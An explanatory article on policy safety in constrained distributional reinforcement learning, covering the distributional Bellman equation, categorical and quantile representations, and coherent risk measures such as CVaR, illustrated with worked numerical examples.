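# Policy safety in constrained distributional reinforcement learning with coherent risk measures

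## From a limit on average cost to the whole distribution of cost

Constrained distributional reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller or driving software, to do a task well while keeping the harm it causes within a limit. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for its actions and shifting towards those that bring more. "Constrained" means that a second number, a cost that represents damage or danger, must stay under a budget. "Distributional" means that the agent learns how likely each possible total cost is, whereas older methods learn only the average total. A coherent risk measure turns this distribution into the single number that the budget limits, and the next section sets out the mathematical properties it must have. The combination matters most where rare accidents are far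 worse than ordinary ones, because an average can hide them.

### The decision problem and its budget

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions from what it observes using a rule called a policy, π, which in practice is usually a neural network. One run of the task is an episode. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and its cost Z is the same sum with a safety cost c(s, a) in place of the reward. Both totals are random because the transitions between states are random, and often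 the policy is too.

A constrained Markov decision process adds the budget d:

maximise E[return] subject to E[Z] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value, or mean. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat this as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning and trace it to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to solve when the problem is small and the probabilities are known. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is then the sum of x(s, a)r(s, a) over all pairs, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a)c(s, a). Both are linear in x, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software handles.

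Altman also showed that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise. Suppose a slow route costs 0, a fast route costs 50 and earns more, and the budget for average cost is 25. The best policy takes the fast route half the time, which meets the budget exactly, but every fast episode costs twice the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues list a much stricter alternative, a limit that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque on a robot's joint or a minimum distance to other cars. Such limits are hard to learn, so designers often enforce them with a separate filter that overrides the policy. Constraints on risk measures fall in the wide range between a limit on the mean and a ban on any violation.

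### Two policies with the same mean

As a running example, suppose policy A earns a return of 8 and has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode. Policy B earns a return of 10, and its cost is 0 in 95% of episodes and 200 in the other 5%. B's mean cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 200 = 10, the same as A's. Both policies therefore satisfy a budget of 25 on mean cost, and B is the better choice under that constraint because its return is higher. No budget d on mean cost can admit A and exclude B, since both policies satisfy it when d is at least 10 and both violate it when d is lower.

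Whether this is a defect depends on what the cost stands for. A company that runs ten thousand episodes and pays for repairs out of one account will pay about 100,000 under either policy, so B's extra return is a real gain. But if a cost of 200 stands for a person in hospital, the low-cost episodes don't make up for it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* makes the general point that bounding the expected cost, which is becoming standard practice, neglects the tail of the distribution, where costs may be prohibitively large.

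Assigning a higher cost to the bad event can rule out policy B when that event is one identifiable step, such as a collision. If a collision has a cost of 1,000, B's mean cost rises to 50, which is over the budget. This approach fails when harm builds up gradually. Suppose each unit of cost is one second spent too close to a pedestrian. Policy A spends ten such seconds in every episode, while policy B spends two hundred in one episode out of twenty. Raising the cost per second multiplies both means by the same factor. The policies differ in the shape of the distribution of Z, and changing the cost of single steps cannot make the mean reflect that shape.

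In 1957, Richard Bellman wrote that ranking policies by an average was "fairly unanimously accepted", as quoted in Bellemare's (2023) lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The slides place this quotation beside a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam, in which well-fed birds and hungry birds made opposite choices between a sure portion of food and a 50–50 gamble.

### The distributional Bellman equation

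Bellman's own equation is the classical tool for computing an expected cost. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Then

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q(S′, A′)],

where S′ and A′ are the random next state and next action. The expected cost from here is the cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from wherever the agent lands. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the recursion and drops the expectation. With Z(s, a) for the random total cost itself,

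Z(s, a) =ᴰ c(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′),

where =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built the modern field on this equation, which they describe as almost as old as Bellman's. They wrote it for rewards. Xiao, Yu and Ying (2024), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence*, give the version for costs.

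The equation also gives a method for computing the distributions. The method starts with any guess at the distribution for every state and action. To update the guess at (s, a), it takes the guessed distribution at each possible next state and action, multiplies every value in it by γ, adds c(s, a), and mixes the results in proportion to how likely each next state and action is. The method repeats this operation, called T.

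Policy B is a small test case. From the start, the agent moves at no cost onto a clear road with probability 0.95 or a blocked road with probability 0.05. Finishing the clear road costs 0 and finishing the blocked road costs 200. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting. The initial guess is zero cost everywhere. The first application of T gives the blocked road a cost of 200 with probability 1, but leaves the start at zero because its update used the initial guess. The second application gives the start the correct distribution, which is 0 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.05. On the same problem, the classical Bellman equation gives only the expected cost at the start, 10, and the 200 cannot be recovered from that number.

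### Why repetition converges

Longer problems do not settle in two steps, so the method needs a proof that repeating T leads to the true distributions. The proof needs a distance between distributions. Let F⁻¹(u) be the quantile function, the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The Wasserstein distance of order p ≥ 1 is

Wₚ(F, G) = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|ᵖ du )^(1/p).

When each policy's episodes are sorted by cost, W₁ is the average absolute difference in cost between episodes of the same rank. For policies A and B it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 190 = 19, although their mean costs are equal. The distance between two tables of distributions, each with one distribution per state and action, is the largest Wₚ between corresponding entries.

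Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, T shrinks this largest distance by at least the factor γ. Adding the same independent cost to two random totals cannot move them further apart, multiplying both by γ multiplies their distance by γ, and mixing over next states gives a distance no greater than that of the worst pair in the mix. One update therefore leaves any two guesses at most γ times as far apart as before, which makes T a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem says that a contraction on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads there from any start. Here the fixed point is the true distribution of cost under the policy. After k updates the remaining error is at most γᵏ times the initial error, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 updates are enough to cut it a hundredfold.

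Whether T is a contraction depends on the choice of distance. It is not a contraction in total variation or in Kullback–Leibler divergence, two more familiar ways of comparing distributions. Total variation measures only how much two distributions overlap. Two spikes at 0 and 200 do not overlap, and they still do not after discounting moves them to 0 and 180, so the total variation distance between them stays the same.

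A learned distribution can have a small Wasserstein error and still be far off about the worst cases. If it is within 1 of the true distribution in W₁, its mean is off by at most 1. The mean of its worst tenth, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) discussed in the next section, can be off by 10, because all of the error may fall in that tenth. Estimating the mean of a tail therefore requires a more accurate distribution than estimating the overall mean, and the required accuracy increases as the tail gets rarer.

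Bellemare and colleagues also show that the contraction holds for evaluating a fixed policy but breaks when the agent also improves the policy by switching to whichever action has the best mean. Their counterexample has a state with two actions. The first gives a reward of 0, and the second gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal chance, so its mean is higher by ε. If the initial estimate is correct except that it puts the second action's rewards at 1 − ε and −1 − ε, an error of 2ε, the agent prefers the first action. After one update, the estimated distribution at the preceding state is a certain 0 instead of a gamble between roughly 1 and −1. For ε = 0.01, an error of 0.02 has become an error of 1. The means still converge quickly, but the distributions need not converge at all. This is a problem for safety because two actions with nearly equal means can have very different tails, as A and B do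 in their costs.

The other limit is that the distribution describes the randomness of outcomes in a given environment, not the agent's ignorance of that environment. There is about an 8% chance that fifty training episodes of policy B include no cost of 200. An agent that learned from such a batch would estimate a distribution with all its weight at zero, and that distribution would not show how little evidence it was based on.

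### Two ways to store a distribution

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so practical algorithms approximate it, and most use one of two approximations. One, the categorical representation, fixes a grid of cost values and learns a probability for each. Bellemare and colleagues introduced it in C51, an algorithm named after its 51 grid values. An update shifts and shrinks the values, so they usually land between grid points. A projection step splits each value's probability between the two nearest points. On a grid of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, 40% of the probability at a cost of 180 goes to 150 and 60% goes to 200, which preserves the mean. Any probability beyond the end of the grid goes to the last point. If the grid stopped at 100, policy B's rare cost would appear as 100 and its mean cost as 5. The designer must therefore know roughly how bad the worst case is before training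 starts, which is a lot to require in a safety problem.

The projection also complicates the convergence proof. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues showed in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that T followed by the projection is still a contraction in Wₚ for p = 1, but in general not for p above 1. They found the Cramér distance a more natural fit. It is the square root of ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, where F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities of a cost of at most x under the two distributions being compared. They used it to give the first convergence proofs for categorical algorithms that learn from samples, in problems small enough for a table. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) restates a companion result that the limit of the categorical updates converges to the true distribution in Cramér distance as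 the number of grid values grows. The distance is not finite for every distribution, as *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric* (2026) points out, but it is finite when costs stay between fixed bounds.

A guarantee in Cramér distance is valid, but it gives little weight to rare, large costs. The cumulative curves of A and B differ by 0.95 between costs of 0 and 10, and by 0.05 between 10 and 200. W₁ is the area between the curves, and the range from 10 to 200 contributes 9.5 of the total of 19, or half. The Cramér distance squares the gaps before integrating, so the same range contributes only 0.475 of 9.5, or 5%.

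The quantile representation turns the grid on its side. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fix N equal probabilities of 1/N and learn the cost value that belongs to each. The best values in the W₁ sense are the quantiles at the midpoints of N equal slices, so for N = 5 they sit at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. To learn the quantile at level τ from a sampled cost z, the algorithm adjusts its estimate θ to reduce the loss

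(z − θ) × τ if z ≥ θ, and (θ − z) × (1 − τ) if z < θ.

At τ = 0.95, the loss penalises an underestimate nineteen times as much per unit as an overestimate, so the estimate settles where only 5% of samples lie above it. Gradients of this loss computed from single samples are correct on average. C51 does not minimise the Wasserstein distance directly because single-sample gradients of that distance are biased. Dabney and colleagues proved that applying T and then the quantile projection is again a contraction, this time in W∞, the largest gap between matching quantiles.

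A quantile model needs no preset range, so the designer doesn't have to guess the worst case. But its resolution is limited, and it misses a tail whose probability is too small relative to the width of its slices. With N = 5, all five of policy B's quantiles are 0, so the model misses the cost of 200. With N = 20, the highest midpoint is 0.975, so one of the twenty values is 200 and the mean is exactly 10.

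Both representations became known through their results on Atari video games. Over 57 games, C51 reached a median score of 178% of a human baseline, against 79% for DQN, the agent it modified, which learned only means. The smoothed version of the quantile method raised the median by a further 33%. These scores are good evidence that learning a distribution helps a neural network learn. But both agents still chose actions by the mean of the learned distribution, so the scores provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of its tails.

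Learning the whole distribution of cost is useful for safety because a designer can then compute its mean, its variance, a quantile or the mean of its worst tenth without further training. An algorithm that estimates only one risk measure has to start training again if the designer chooses a different one.

### Where "policy safety" comes from

The term "policy safety" comes from a research project on safety guarantees through distributional reinforcement learning at the University of Michigan, Arizona State University and The Ohio State University. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports the project through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $10.9 million programme funded jointly with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Arizona State University's project record, *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists a sum of $750,000 and a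 term from October 2023 to September 2027.

*Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at an NSF workshop, divides the project's goal of end-to-end safety into three parts. Policy safety requires the trained policy to keep a risk measure of its cost within the budget, which means solving a risk-sensitive constrained distributional problem. Exploration safety concerns the harm done while the agent is still learning. An agent that has to learn how dangerous policy B is by running it will need twenty episodes, on average, to meet its first cost of 200. Environmental safety concerns a world that differs from the model or changes over time. If the blocked road turns up in 10% of episodes instead of 5%, B's mean cost doubles to 20, which is still within a budget of 25 on the mean.

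Zhang and Weng (2021) had already combined constraints with learned distributions in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, before the problem had its current name. Their model accepts limits on the mean, CVaR, the variance or the probability of reaching bad states. The project's first algorithm covers only part of its definition of the problem. It comes from Xiao and colleagues, two of whom also belong to the project team, and minimises a coherent risk measure of cost, with no separate reward and no budget. Adding the constraint back turns out to be a substantial step.

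### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Claims about policy safety rest on very different kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Axioms and derivations, such as the contraction argument above, hold without exception wherever their assumptions hold, but a derivation cannot establish whether a given robot or road satisfies those assumptions. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, but it does not show how common such cases are. Bellemare and colleagues noted that it remained to be seen whether the instability in their own counterexample arises in practice.

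The value of a convergence proof depends on what the algorithm converges to. Xiao and colleagues prove that their method reaches, in finitely many steps, a point where small changes to the policy no longer reduce the risk. The policy at that point need not be the best one, or even an acceptable one. They also tested the method in a simulated grid where an agent walks near a cliff edge, and it found a safe policy from far fewer samples than an earlier method used. Such experiments show that an algorithm can work, with its approximations in place, in the environments tested. They can also measure how often rare events happen, if there are enough episodes. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens in fewer than one episode in a thousand, about 3,000 episodes must pass without a disaster.

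A simulator can supply 3,000 episodes overnight. A physical robot usually cannot, so robot trials are weak evidence about rare harm, although they are the best evidence that a policy works with real sensors, delays and friction. Language-model experiments have plenty of episodes because a model can produce text easily, but the cost is typically a score that another trained model assigns to the text. Lowering the tail of bad scores reduces harm only to the extent that the scores track harm, and the scoring model may be least reliable on the worst texts.

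## What makes a risk measure coherent

A risk measure ρ turns the random cost Z into the single number that a budget limits. The mean is one risk measure and the largest possible cost is another. Many more lie between them, and some rank policies unreasonably. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen et al., 1999) sets out four properties that a risk measure should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. The paper is about finance, where ρ(Z) is the capital that a bank must hold against possible losses.

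In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) apply the argument to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that approves a robot only after its owner has deposited enough money to cover the damage it might do. The deposit is ρ(Z), and each axiom is a rule that a reasonable agency would follow in setting it.

### The four axioms

Let Z and Z′ be two random costs that depend on the same chance events, such as the weather and the movements of pedestrians. An outcome is one complete way in which those events can turn out. The first axiom is monotonicity:

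if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).

If one policy costs no more than another in any weather and any traffic, its risk cannot be higher. The second axiom, translation invariance, concerns a fixed cost c:

ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.

If a new toll adds exactly 5 to the cost of every episode, the risk rises by 5. This keeps ρ in the same units as the cost itself, so that comparing it with a budget d makes sense. The third axiom is positive homogeneity, for any number k ≥ 0:

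ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z).

A designer who switches from seconds to minutes divides every cost by 60. Under this axiom the risk also falls by a factor of 60, and if the designer converts the budget too, exactly the same policies stay within it. The fourth axiom is subadditivity:

ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Subadditivity means that merging two of a bank's portfolios never creates extra risk. For a policy, Z and Z′ are usually parts of one total, such as damage from collisions and damage to cargo. If one team of engineers keeps the risk from collisions at or below 15 and another keeps the risk to cargo at or below 10, subadditivity guarantees that the total risk is at most 25.

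Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together imply that ρ is convex. For any share w between 0 and 1,

ρ(wZ + (1 − w)Z′) ≤ wρ(Z) + (1 − w)ρ(Z′).

In finance, the left side is the risk of a portfolio that holds two assets in the proportions w and 1 − w, so convexity means that diversifying gives a risk no higher than the weighted average of the two assets' risks. Mixing two safe policies can still give an unsafe policy, because convexity applies to weighted averages of the costs themselves, and choosing a policy at random mixes their distributions instead. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies incurs the full cost of whichever policy it runs.

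Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of costs. A random choice between two policies can exceed a CVaR budget that each policy meets on its own. Take α = 0.1 and a budget of 100. A policy that costs 100 in every episode has a CVaR of 100. So does policy B from the previous section, which costs 200 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, because its worst tenth is half 200s and half zeros. If a coin toss decides between the two policies, 2.5% of episodes cost 200 and the next worst 7.5% cost 100, so the CVaR is 125, which is over budget. This cannot happen under a limit on mean cost, because the mean of a mixture is the average of the two means. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, note more generally that the distributions acceptable under CVaR do not form a convex set.

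### Measures that break an axiom

Dissatisfaction with value at risk (VaR) helped to motivate the axioms. VaR is a quantile, the lowest cost level that Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a junction and then a car park, and each crossing independently causes damage of 100 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, each crossing has a VaR of 0 because its probability of damage is below 0.05. The probability of damage over the whole trip is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 0.05, so the trip has a VaR of 100. This exceeds the sum of the two separate VaRs, which violates subadditivity. Two teams using VaR could therefore each certify one crossing as free of risk even though the whole trip exceeds the robot's risk budget.

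The CVaR of the same trip is less than the sum of the CVaRs of its two places. Each place has a CVaR of 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80, so the sum is 160. The worst 5% of trips consists of the 0.16% with damage in both places and a further 4.84% with damage in one, so the trip's CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

VaR also does not depend on how large the costs beyond the quantile are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two cost distributions, each with three values that have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The values are 1, 2 and 3 in the first, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion in the second. At α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR accepts a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion to lower the VaR by 0.01. This problem does not arise for normally distributed costs with α up to 0.5, because VaR then equals the mean plus a fixed multiple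 of the standard deviation. But if a policy usually does no harm and occasionally does a great deal, its cost distribution is far from normal.

Penalising risk by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean breaks monotonicity. Suppose the multiple is 1 and a cost is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so it scores 1.2. A certain cost of 1 scores only 1, although it is never lower and is sometimes higher. The first cost scores worse because its zero-cost episodes raise the standard deviation by more than they lower the mean.

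Using the variance instead leads to the same problem. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot using this measure chooses the second, even though its cost is never lower and sometimes higher. Their table of measures and axioms also wrongly lists mean plus variance as failing translation invariance. Adding a constant c to the cost raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so the axiom holds.

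One fix is to count only deviations above the mean. The upper semideviation is the square root of E[((Z − E[Z])₊)²], where x₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For the cost that is 1 with probability 0.9, the mean plus one semideviation is about 0.995, which is below the certain cost of 1, as monotonicity requires. The mean plus a weighted semideviation is coherent as long as the weight is at most 1.

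The entropic risk measure, popular in control theory, replaces Z by an exponential before averaging:

e_γ(Z) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)].

Entropic risk approaches the mean as γ falls towards 0 and the worst case as γ grows. It satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but not positive homogeneity. With γ = 0.01, policy B has an entropic risk of 27.7, within a budget of 30. If a programmer doubles all costs and the budget, perhaps because the network trains better on larger numbers, the risk rises to 130.3 against a budget of 60, so the same policy is now far over the limit. Since doubling a cost is the same as adding it to itself, this example also shows that entropic risk is not subadditive.

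The table gives the value of each measure for policy B and for policy A, which costs exactly 10 in every episode.

| Risk measure | Policy A | Policy B | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | none |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 0 | subadditivity |
| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | 10 | 27.7 | homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Mean plus one upper semideviation | 10 | 52.5 | none |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 10 | 53.6 | monotonicity |
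| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Worst case | 10 | 200 | none |

VaR is the only measure in the table that ranks B as safer than A. But a measure that breaks an axiom can still rank policies well. The mean plus one standard deviation also breaks one, yet for policy B it is within about 1 of the coherent semideviation measure, because nearly all of B's spread comes from its bad episodes.

### Defining and computing CVaR

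CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du.

Many papers label CVaR by 1 − α, so their 95% CVaR is CVaR at α = 0.05 here. CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk. At α = 1, it equals the mean.

CVaR is often described as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR. This is correct when the distribution has no jumps, but Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, explain that it can be badly wrong otherwise. At α = 0.1, policy B has a VaR of 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so the conditional mean equals the overall mean, 10, while the correct CVaR is 100. The conditional mean is also not coherent, since in the junction and car park example it is 4 for each place but about 102 for the trip. It also jumps as α changes. For policy B it is 200 when α is just below 0.05 and 10 when α is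 exactly 0.05.

Acerbi and Tasche avoid this by splitting the probability that sits exactly at the quantile and counting only enough of it to fill the worst fraction α. For policy B, the worst tenth consists of the 5% of episodes with a cost of 200 and another 5% drawn from the 95% with a cost of 0. They show that CVaR, defined this way, is coherent for every distribution whose tail has a finite mean. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* also derives its coherence for discrete losses, which matter in practice because a finite set of samples is always discrete.

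CVaR is easy to estimate from samples. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the mean of the worst nα of n independent samples converges to CVaR as n grows, even when the corresponding estimate of VaR does not converge. For policy B at α = 0.05, the sample quantile keeps switching between 0 and 200 as the agent runs more episodes, because the share of bad episodes keeps moving above and below 5%. The mean of the worst 5% of episodes converges to 200. CVaR can be estimated from a learned quantile model in the same way, by averaging the worst quantiles. With twenty quantiles for policy B, the top two are 200 and 0, and their average, 100, is the correct CVaR at α = 0.1.

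For optimisation, the most useful result is a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of G(t), where G(t) = t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α.

One way to understand G is to think of t as a reserve that the designer pays in advance. Any cost above the reserve is then charged at the higher price of 1/α per unit. Raising t by a small amount δ adds δ to the advance payment and saves about δ × P(Z > t)/α on the excess. This is worth doing as long as P(Z > t) is greater than α, so G falls until t reaches VaR, and it does not fall after that. Writing v for VaR, the value of G at the minimum is

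v + E[(Z − v)₊]/α = (E[Z; Z > v] + v(α − P(Z > v)))/α,

where E[Z; Z > v] is the contribution to the mean from costs above v. The second term in the bracket fills up the rest of the worst fraction α with outcomes that cost exactly v. The right side is therefore the mean of the worst fraction α, with the same splitting rule as Acerbi and Tasche use.

For policy B at α = 0.1, G(t) = t + 0.05(200 − t)/0.1 = 100 + 0.5t for t between 0 and 200, and G(t) = 100 − 9t for negative t. The minimum is 100, at t = 0.

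CVaR depends on VaR, which changes whenever the policy changes, often in jumps. The formula avoids having to find VaR first, because for a fixed t, G involves only an ordinary expectation, which an algorithm can estimate by averaging over sampled episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that minimising G over the decision and t together gives the decision with the lowest CVaR, along with its VaR. In their application, investors choose the shares of assets in a portfolio, the joint problem is convex, and with sampled returns it becomes a linear program. The formula still holds for a neural-network policy, but the problem is generally no longer convex, because cost is not a convex function of the network's weights.

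CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy whose CVaR is within budget also has a VaR within budget. Föllmer and Weber report that CVaR is the smallest convex risk measure that is never below VaR, among those that depend only on the cost distribution. CVaR can be much more cautious than VaR. At α = 0.1, policy B has a CVaR of 100 even though its cost exceeds 0 in only 5% of episodes.

### The worst expectation over a risk envelope

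Every coherent risk measure has another form that makes the axioms easier to understand. It is the highest expected cost over a set U of alternative probability distributions, known as the risk envelope:

ρ(Z) = max over Q in U of E_Q[Z].

Such a maximum satisfies each of the axioms. If Z never exceeds Z′, its expectation is no higher than that of Z′ under any Q. Adding c to the cost adds c to every expectation, and multiplying the cost by k multiplies every expectation by k. The Q that is worst for Z + Z′ need not be worst for Z or Z′ alone, so the maximum for the sum cannot exceed the sum of the two maxima.

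Conversely, when there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure is the worst average cost over some set U of probability distributions. The costs with ρ(Z) ≤ 0 form a closed convex cone, so sums and positive multiples of acceptable costs are also acceptable. For any cost outside this cone, there is a weighted sum over outcomes that is positive for that cost and at most zero for every cost inside. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and translation invariance allows them to be scaled to sum to 1. The weights are therefore probabilities, and U is the set of all such weightings. Artzner and colleagues describe this result as the universality of scenario-based methods, where each distribution in U is a scenario.

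The mean has an envelope with a single member, the original distribution P. The worst case has an envelope that contains every distribution over the outcomes. For CVaR, Q may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Let L be the factor by which Q changes each probability, which mathematicians call its density with respect to P. Then 0 ≤ L ≤ 1/α and E[L] = 1, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. For any such L and any number t,

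E[LZ] = t + E[L(Z − t)] ≤ t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α.

The right side is G(t), so no reweighted expectation can exceed the minimum of G, which is CVaR. The Q that reaches CVaR multiplies the probabilities of outcomes by 1/α, starting with the most costly, until the total reaches 1.

At α = 0.1 the cap is 10. For policy B, the probability of a blocked road then rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the probability of a clear road falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The expected cost under these probabilities is 0.5 × 200 = 100, which matches the other calculations. At α = 0.05 the cap is 20, so the probability of a blocked road rises to 1 and the CVaR is 200.

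An envelope therefore also gives some protection against errors in the estimated probabilities, but not against an event that never occurred in training, because multiplying an estimated probability of zero by 10 still gives zero.

### Families of coherent measures

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by giving every quantile of cost a weight. With F⁻¹(u) again standing for the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed,

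ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ h(u) F⁻¹(u) du,

where the weights h(u) are non-negative, average 1, and never decrease as u increases. CVaR gives weight 1/α to the worst fraction α and no weight to the rest. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones, which breaks the rule that h must not decrease. A designer who cares about both ordinary and extreme costs could use half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1. This gives weight 0.5 to the best nine-tenths of episodes and 5.5 to the worst tenth, and policy B has a risk of 55.

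The same measures also arise from distorting probabilities. For a cost that is never negative, the mean is the area under the curve P(Z > x). A distortion risk measure replaces this curve by g(P(Z > x)), where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1:

ρ(Z) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(Z > x)) dx.

A distortion risk measure is coherent if its distortion function g is concave, so that it inflates small probabilities of high cost. CVaR uses g(p) = min(p/α, 1). VaR uses a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at p = α, which is not concave. MINVAR uses g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and equals the expected cost of the worst of n independent episodes. For policy B with n = 10, this is 200 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 80. A fleet operator may find it easier to choose n than α.

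Other envelopes limit how far Q may be from P overall. A φ-divergence measures this distance as E[φ(L)], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, and the envelope contains every Q within a chosen radius of P. Choosing φ(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a radius of log 10, the probability of a blocked road in policy B can rise to about 0.885, which gives a risk of 177. Under CVaR at α = 0.1 it can rise only to 0.5, because CVaR caps each outcome's probability at 10 times its value under P. CVaR is also a φ-divergence risk measure, with φ equal to 0 up to 1/α and infinite above it.

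Kusuoka's theorem, which he proved in 2001, shows how these measures relate to CVaR. It concerns risk measures that depend only on the distribution of cost, a property called law invariance. In the form that Föllmer and Weber give, which assumes that the underlying probability space can produce continuous random variables, a law-invariant coherent measure is always

ρ(Z) = sup over μ in M of ∫ CVaR_α(Z) μ(dα),

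where each μ is a set of weights on the levels α and M is a collection of such weightings. A spectral measure needs only one μ. Measures such as the mean plus upper semideviation need many, and the measure uses whichever weighting gives the highest result.

By the theorem, if one policy's CVaR is no higher than another's at every α, its risk is no higher under any law-invariant coherent measure. For example, policy A has a CVaR of 10 at every level, while policy B's CVaR is the smaller of 10/α and 200, which is never below 10. A is therefore at least as safe as B under all these measures, and strictly safer under all except the mean. Two measures can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders only if the policies' CVaR curves cross, in which case choosing a measure means deciding which part of the tail matters.

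A learned cost distribution is enough to compute any law-invariant coherent measure, but not every coherent measure is law-invariant. For example, a regulator might name three scenarios, such as fog, ice and night driving, and take the highest of their average costs. This measure is coherent, but an agent that has learned only the distribution of total cost cannot compute it, because that distribution does not show which costs belong to which scenario.

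### The dispute over the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots need a principled choice of risk measure because the usual ones, expected cost and worst-case cost, are unsuitable. Passengers would not be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average, and a car that minimised its worst-case cost would never drive. They call changing the cost function until the robot behaves well "cost function hacking", which can itself produce irrational behaviour. They note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014, and suggest that regulators could one day approve risk measures for robots in a similar way.

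Besides coherence, they require law invariance and comonotone additivity. Comonotone additivity means that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks, because neither cost offsets the other. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the spectral measures.

The argument for subadditivity is strongest under its original assumption that costs are in money. When robots share a deposit, savings from one can pay for another's damage, so subadditivity follows naturally. Injuries are harder to pool. If an ambulance service can handle only one crash at a time, two at once may be much more than twice as bad as one. Subadditivity can still hold for the recorded cost, but only because that cost omits the extra harm. The designer then has to include the interaction in the cost function, which brings back some of the difficulty the axioms were supposed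 to remove.

Majumdar and Pavone also have doubts about subadditivity. They describe a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the risk of each task on its own means. They leave open whether such low-level control tasks need different axioms.

Positive homogeneity has faced the strongest objections in finance. Under a coherent measure, a position that needs no extra capital still needs none at a million times the size, even though it might then be impossible to sell. Föllmer and Weber find this questionable. A fixed safety budget avoids this problem because costs are not negative, and any positive risk will exceed the budget if scaled up enough. But the axiom still requires risk to grow in proportion to harm. If the bad episodes of policy B cost 2,000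 instead of 200, its CVaR rises tenfold, while its entropic risk at γ = 0.01 rises about sixtyfold, to 1,700. Someone who thinks a disaster ten times as large is more than ten times as bad may prefer entropic risk.

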